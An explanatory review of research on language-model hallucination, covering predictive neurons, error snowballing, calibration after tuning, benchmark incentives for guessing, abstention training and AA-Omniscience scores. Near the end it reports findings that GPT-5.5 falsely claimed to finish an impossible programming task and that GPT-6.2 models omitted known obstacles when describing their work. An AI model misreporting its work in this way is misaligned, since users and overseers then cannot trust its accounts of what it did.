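A neuron is one unit in a layer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. They tested six open models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. For each model, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets by how much each neuron contributed at the words containing the answer, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible.

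Classifiers built on fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons labelled between 70 and 84 per cent of answers to new TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They usually worked on invented entities as well, with 96.7 per cent accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, but accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 43.1 per cent, which is worse than chance. The classifiers also beat chance on the corresponding base models, and tuning had changed the selected neurons relatively little. These results agree with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the relevant signals exist before tuning.

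Gao and colleagues then amplified and suppressed the neurons. Amplifying them generally made models more willing to accept false premises (as in a question about a cat's feathers), follow misleading text, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety. Only the test with false premises comes close to measuring fabrication, though over-compliance is an attractive explanation for it.

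Later work supports the claim that these neurons predict hallucinations much more than the claim that they control them. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six subjects in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant.

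Their subjects included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code. A wrong answer to either is an error but hardly a fabrication, so the test may exaggerate how badly the classifiers transfer between factual subjects. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used only factual questions and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions people typed into a search engine.

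But the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across three sets of questions were not special, since 19 closely tracked neurons that the procedure had left out, and none was selected for all three sets. The labels also mixed two behaviours, because they counted an explicit refusal as a wrong answer. Switching the neurons off reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2 per cent. The effect was statistically significant, but anyone hoping to remove fabrications by deleting the neurons behind them would want accuracy to rise.

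### How one wrong token commits the rest of an answer

A model can make a false statement even when it has the relevant fact. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake changes the probabilities of everything that follows. If a user asks whether 323 is prime and the model happens to begin with "Yes", the most likely continuation is an explanation of why 323 is prime, even if the same model would correctly state that 17 × 19 is 323 when asked separately.

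Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this effect and measured it in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of questions on which the models often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. In those cases, the model could recognise the error but had produced it to fit its earlier answer.

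*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations learned in training and strengthened by earlier text. For example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely later, whether or not he belongs in the answer. Wrong answers earlier in a conversation can also make later answers more likely to be wrong.

Snowballing persists in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that an unsupported claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio increased with model size. Some of this reflects topics about which a model has learned little. Among answers with both kinds of claim, the ratio ranged from 1.08 to 1.71, and even this may reflect only that the harder details of a topic occur together. A higher ratio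 also does not mean that larger models fabricate more overall, since it can rise because claims that follow a supported one have become more reliable.

Unlike ChatGPT in 2023, reasoning models can write out a mistake, detect the contradiction and revise their reasoning before answering. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting a wrong first step into the model's reasoning and letting it continue. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 per cent in accuracy, but Qwen3-235B-A22B lost none. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also inserted errors, and only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss. The ordinary instruction-tuned models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also corrected themselves, recovering about as often as QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, on a set of mathematics problems.

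Both studies date from June 2025, so they do not cover the newest commercial models. The first study concentrated on open models because commercial services generally do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. Both studies concern mistakes that further reasoning can expose. A model can redo a calculation, but if its training text never gave a person's birthday, further reasoning gives it nothing to check the date against.

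## How instruction tuning changes what models claim to know

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and significantly less so afterwards. The chart uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter (A, B, C and D), sorted these probabilities into bins, and counted how often the letters in each bin were right.

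On average, the tuned and untuned versions of the model did equally well on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. The tuned version did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Tuning removed some false answers but made the model's probabilities less useful for identifying those that remained.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with human feedback was poorly calibrated. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 spread the probability out and largely restored calibration on several tests. With only two options, this turns a probability of 95 per cent into about 76 per cent. The options stay in the same order, so the tuned model must have kept some information about which answers were doubtful.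 The paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no single temperature can correct.

Open models show the same change. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B is well calibrated on MMLU before tuning and significantly overconfident after it. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence in several instruction-tuned models, even though they were tuned on different data. It also tested label smoothing, in which the training target gives every token a little probability instead of giving it all to the token in the example. This reduced calibration error and had a negligible effect on accuracy.

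Much less is known about current commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of tests but no calibration figure. The review is informal, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

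### Calibration over meanings

The same answer can be worded in many ways, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, the confidence is 70 per cent.

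More than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

Pretraining never scores a model on meanings, so the base models' result needs explaining. The proposed explanation, as with calibration over whole texts, is that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that a simple adjustment would fix. Here the adjustment is to raise or lower the probability of every wording of an answer together, which is simple only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve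 it. They have only partial proofs for the other steps, so the explanation depends heavily on the experiments.

Reinforcement learning removes the pressure on a model to be calibrated and can reverse it. Suppose a model's information makes one answer 60 per cent likely to be right and another 40 per cent likely. If the model is calibrated and gives the answers in those proportions, it is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 60 per cent of the time. Training that rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0 should therefore push the model towards complete confidence in the likelier answer, even though that answer has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

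Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which stage of tuning harms calibration. The version tuned only on example answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, was better calibrated than the version tuned further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. Tuning on example answers probably harms calibration too, given the overconfidence that the label-smoothing study found, but calibration in these models worsened more with preference training.

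Having models write out intermediate steps also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, sometimes by making the models appear underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but led the other answers by only a small margin.

These measures all need probabilities or many samples, but a user usually sees only one answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report from earlier work that, in tuned models, confidence stated in words is sometimes better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. They also cite a 2026 finding that tuned models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to paraphrasing of the question.

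### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never score below an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays should score about 2.7 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that abstains on all of them scores 0.

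Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that fails to help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a fabrication may score higher than "I don't know" even on this test.

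Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and an abstention scores 0, the expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller. The table gives the expected score for answers at three levels of confidence.

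| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* article gives the correct figure of 3. It also describes an equivalent scheme with no negative marks, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns the threshold value, t.

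### Two models with similar accuracy

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. OpenAI compares o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on its website. Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison for *Nature*, once with the questions alone and once with an added statement that wrong answers carried no penalty and the model should always make its best guess.

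| Test | Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published figures | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| OpenAI's published figures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| Rerun, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Rerun, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

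In the published figures, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 per error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The newer model is clearly better by that measure, but it would have scored higher by declining every question, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

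When instructed to guess in the rerun, GPT-5-mini made nearly as many errors as o4-mini. This suggests that much of the difference between the two models is in when they answer rather than abstain.

It is harder to show that grading caused o4-mini to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores, and so keep whatever leads to good guessing. This is plausible, but they do not measure how developers make these choices. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so the incentive is evidently not decisive.

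### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question that states how its answer will be scored an "open rubric" question. In February 2026 they tested the idea on SimpleQA with four commercial models. Each model answered every question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt this check.

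| Model | Accuracy on plain questions, without and with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty, the check raised every score. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with the penalty applied whether or not the question mentioned it.

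The models still answered far too often when errors carried a heavy penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the stated penalty was zero, but there they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that gain is little evidence about abstention. A larger limitation is that the experiment involved no training. It shows that open rubrics would favour a more careful system, but whether a model developed under them would fabricate less when an ordinary user asks a question without stating a penalty remains unknown.

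### Teaching a model facts it lacks

Tuning on example answers can encourage fabrication even if every example is true. If an example states a fact that the base model never learned, tuning trains the model to give a specific answer without the knowledge to support it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt and sampling some of the answers at a temperature of 0.5, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

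The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, avoided most of the harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the training data. By then, the accuracy of a copy tuned only on unknown facts had fallen from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent on the test questions overall, and from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent on facts that the base model had reliably got right. A copy tuned only on such reliable facts hardly changed, with overall accuracy moving from 40.5 to 40.0 per cent.

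A simple equation fitted the results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole tuning set. The harm also spread to question types absent from the tuning data, where it was a little over a third as large. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of answering without support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later offered a narrower explanation, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

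Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and only short answers, and they used wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucinations. Developers have still acted on the idea. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched the tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Rewards for sounding right

People's ratings can also favour confident answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which users tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check correct ones that sounded hesitant. If the raters who supply human feedback react the same way and cannot check a date, they will prefer "15 June" to "I don't know", and reinforcement learning will make confident answers more common. Direct measurements of raters would strengthen this inference from how users behave. Human feedback can also increase sycophancy, where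 a model shifts its answer or its confidence to agree with the user.

Training for reasoning often doesn't use raters. Developers typically give a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the accuracy score, but it changes the model directly, so the argument about guessing applies without any assumptions about how developers choose between models.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. They calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence. An error of 0.37 means the two differ by 37 percentage points on average.

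On HotpotQA, ordinary reasoning training raised accuracy from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent and reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly moved (53.3 to 53.9 per cent) and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between samples, whereas these figures use a confidence number that the model writes down, so the base model's poor calibration here does not contradict their findings.

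Damani and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini among reports that reasoning models hallucinate more. Later models show that reasoning need not increase hallucination. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning, and the SimpleQA figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini are consistent with this.

### Training for honest confidence

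Damani and colleagues replaced the usual reward with one that also depends on the stated confidence, q:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if wrong. At 80 per cent confidence, a correct answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. A wrong answer at 10 per cent confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore gains both by stating its confidence accurately and by finding the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive about −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would receive 0, so a model could increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes.

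To create real uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the training questions. The new reward gave nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA as ordinary training (62.1 per cent) and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six other sets, accuracy was 56.2 per cent and the error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

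Damani and colleagues trained a version for mathematics that they first tuned on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the lowest calibration error of any version they trained, 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects. However, the tuning may have lowered its accuracy on other subjects, which was 43.8 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for the base model. All of these results come from one small model.

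Other researchers train a model's confidence without asking it to state that confidence as a number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that makes agreement among a model's sampled answers a better sign that they are correct. This would address the problem Nakkiran and colleagues found in tuned models.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can fabricate, and Damani and colleagues' reward does not discourage it from answering. The expected reward, p², is never negative, so the model gains nothing by withholding a birthday that it is almost certain to get wrong. Its reward is highest when it gives the date with a very low confidence score, which helps only a reader who notices the score.

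### Training to abstain, and its cost

Gekhman and colleagues also tried teaching the model to decline questions. In a tuning set of half known and half unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model tuned on this set answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. The model tuned on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right.

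Wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent of all questions, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent. The model lost roughly one correct answer for every five errors it avoided, which is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about a fifth of a right answer. Relabelling also protected the model from overtraining, since accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent after 50 passes.

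The SimpleQA reruns allow a similar estimate for commercial models. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, so it could have correctly answered fewer than one in ten of the questions it had declined. Claude Opus 4.5's scores imply that it declined about a third of the questions when it was not instructed to guess. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when it was, so it could probably have correctly answered around a quarter of the questions it had declined.

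Whether such refusals are needless depends on what the user would do with a wrong answer. Someone looking for a lead to check might welcome an answer with a one-in-four chance of being right. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a hundred such answers would earn 25 points and lose 75.

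## How fabrication is measured, and how current models score

*AA-Omniscience* is a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the test was 1 per cent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only 1 billion parameters. The company's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a rate of 92 per cent on the same test for GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model from OpenAI. The small model had the lower rate because it declined nearly every question. Rates from different tests vary even more, because some tests keep only hard questions and because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

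### Three ways to count the same errors

o4-mini got 75 of every 100 SimpleQA questions wrong and declined to answer 1. Kalai and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all the questions, for a hallucination rate of 75 per cent. Dividing by the questions the model did not get right gives 99 per cent (75/76), and dividing by the questions it answered gives 76 per cent (75/99). For the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, the three rates are 26, 33 and 54 per cent.

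The first rate is the chance that a user who asks such a question receives a false answer. The second describes what the model does when it can't supply the right answer, and the third is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. A model can improve the first two by declining more often, but it can improve the third only by declining the questions it is more likely to get wrong or by learning more.

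### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it narrowed a vague question about a contract-law case to a Privy Council decision from 2020 and dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. The rates therefore describe models near the limits of their knowledge, and everyday questions should produce far fewer errors.

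The models have no search tool or documents. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This resembles an open rubric but has no stated penalty. People rarely add such an instruction to their own questions, so models may guess more in ordinary use than in the test.

A grading model then compares each response with a reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three measures are:

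accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports an accuracy of 57 per cent, a hallucination rate of 86 per cent and an index of 20 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The hallucination rate is for a slightly lower reasoning setting than the other two figures, but the three are consistent. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 per cent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of these, or about 37 per cent of all the questions, and abstained or gave partially correct answers on the remaining 6 per cent. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives the index of 20.

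The 86 per cent figure is more than twice the share of GPT-5.5's answers that are false. The rate can also rise while errors fall. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it was wrong on about 49 per cent of all questions. GPT-5.5 made about a quarter fewer errors than GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher because the rate is a share of the questions a model does not answer correctly, and GPT-5.5 had fewer of those.

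### Low rates from models that know little

MiniCPM5-1B comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese laboratory. Its index of −1 appears in Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). The index and the hallucination rate together determine accuracy:

accuracy = (index/100 + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

MiniCPM5-1B's index of −1 and rate of 1 per cent imply an accuracy of zero, or about 1 per cent at most after allowing for rounding, so it is unusable as a source of expert facts. It has the lowest rate because it attempts almost no questions. Its abstentions do prevent a great many false statements, since comparable models that guess score between −70 and −89 on the index.

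The larger MiniCPM5-2B answers more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempts 29 per cent of the questions and answers 8 per cent of all the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 22 per cent. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, and the last row excludes partially correct answers.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5.5 | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37% | 20% |
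| Questions not answered correctly (the published rate) | 86% | 22% |
| Right and wrong answers only | 39% | 72% |

When the small model answers, it is wrong almost three times out of four, compared with two times out of five for GPT-5.5, yet it looks about four times as reliable by the published rate. A commenter on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, noted that models of this size can get a good rate by refusing often, even without much knowledge, so readers should also check accuracy and the share of questions answered.

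The index handles this better, but it has a weakness that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their 2025 results. This matters less now that the best models score far above zero, but the problem persists in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10 per cent of that ranking on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5 per cent on 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined everything would earn full marks on the second part.

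### Standings in November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because its questions are harder, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

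At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out later that month, so they are not in these standings. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, and random variation in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so the gap between second and third place could be due to chance.

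Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its index of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. By the formula above, it was right on about 59 per cent of questions and wrong on fewer than 5 per cent. Per 100 questions, Claude gave about 9 more right answers than Gemini and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2.

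Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. It was outside the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48 per cent. A model with accuracy anywhere near that figure answers many questions correctly, which makes this result very different from MiniCPM5-1B's, but Argon still gave fewer right answers than the leaders.

### Splitting long answers into claims

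The answer to an AA-Omniscience question is a name, a date or a number. A long answer may contain dozens of statements, and a single grade would not show how many are false. The usual solution is to have a model split the answer into claims, check each against a reference, and report the share that fail.

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: the place, the year, the number of prizes and their subject. The last is false, because her second prize was in chemistry, so the error rate is 25 per cent. If the program treats the place and year of birth as one claim, the rate becomes 33 per cent. Two studies that split text differently may therefore report different rates for the same model.

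The unit of counting matters even more. If 2 per cent of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one false claim. Unsupported claims tend to occur together, as the study of Qwen3 models found, so the real figure would be lower. A developer could still report similar results as errors in either "2 per cent of claims" or "more than half of answers".

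A model can also improve its claim-by-claim rate by saying very little or by padding an answer with safe statements, so some tests also require answers to be complete. In MLCR-AA, which uses long medical records, at least two of three judging models must find that the answer is complete and that none of its claims contradicts the record.

A checklist of required points can't replace checking the claims in an answer. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, gives its judge the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, so an invented figure that no criterion mentions could pass. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, also used only a checklist at first. Version 1.1 compares each piece of work with the source files and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

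### Errors by the automated judge

Grading models also make mistakes. If one wrongly failed 2 per cent of right answers, GPT-5.5's index would drop by a little over 2 points, because each mistake removes a right answer and adds a wrong one, but its hallucination rate would stay at about 86 per cent. For a cautious model that is right on 50 per cent of questions, wrong on 2 per cent and declines the rest, the same grading errors would raise the hallucination rate from 4 to about 6 per cent. Small differences among the lowest rates therefore depend heavily on the quality of the grading.

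For claims, the effect can be larger still. If 2 per cent of claims are false, and the judge misses a fifth of those and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the true ones, the measured rate is:

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.045

The measured rate would be 4.5 per cent, more than double the actual rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims would be true. Researchers can correct for this by having people grade a sample to learn how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

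Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human grading better than the three other models they tried, including GPT-5. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that when it upgraded the graders in its wider set of tests in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings hardly changed. It attributes the rise to more robust grading, which suggests that the old graders had been marking some good answers wrong. Rankings are therefore probably more trustworthy than exact percentages.

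A judge may also favour models from its own family. For tests of writing and analysis, Artificial Analysis reduces this bias by using panels of three judges from different developers. AA-Omniscience relies on a single judge, but comparing a short answer with a key leaves less room for favouritism. The hardest decision is probably whether an imprecise answer is partially correct or incorrect, and only an incorrect one raises the hallucination rate.

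### Developers' own reports

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety and performance, with most major models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the November 2026 card in which OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This self-reported result concerns completed tasks, so it can't be compared with a rate of factual errors. The fault is related, though, because a user who reads that a job went smoothly may be as misled as one who reads an invented date.

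Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a more direct form of fabrication. When it gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. A model that has just failed a task has information about the outcome, whereas it may have none about a person's birthday, so abstaining more often on trivia questions would not necessarily reduce these false claims.

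OpenAI also claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test. This result is again self-reported. A pass requires complete work with no material hallucinations, so the result alone doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra fabricates less. Claude may have failed more often because it left something out.

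### More knowledge or more abstention

The original AA-Omniscience ran from November 2025 to the autumn of 2026, so we can use it to separate two kinds of progress. The table splits the results of several leading models into right answers, wrong answers and everything else. The last two categories and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Date of result | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
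|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 53% | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |

Models' knowledge has clearly grown, with the highest accuracy rising from 39 per cent when the test came out to 67 per cent ten months later. Some of this rise may be because the researchers selected questions that the models of 2025 found hard, and later models may not have exactly the same gaps. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that larger models tend to be more accurate but do not reliably score better on the index.

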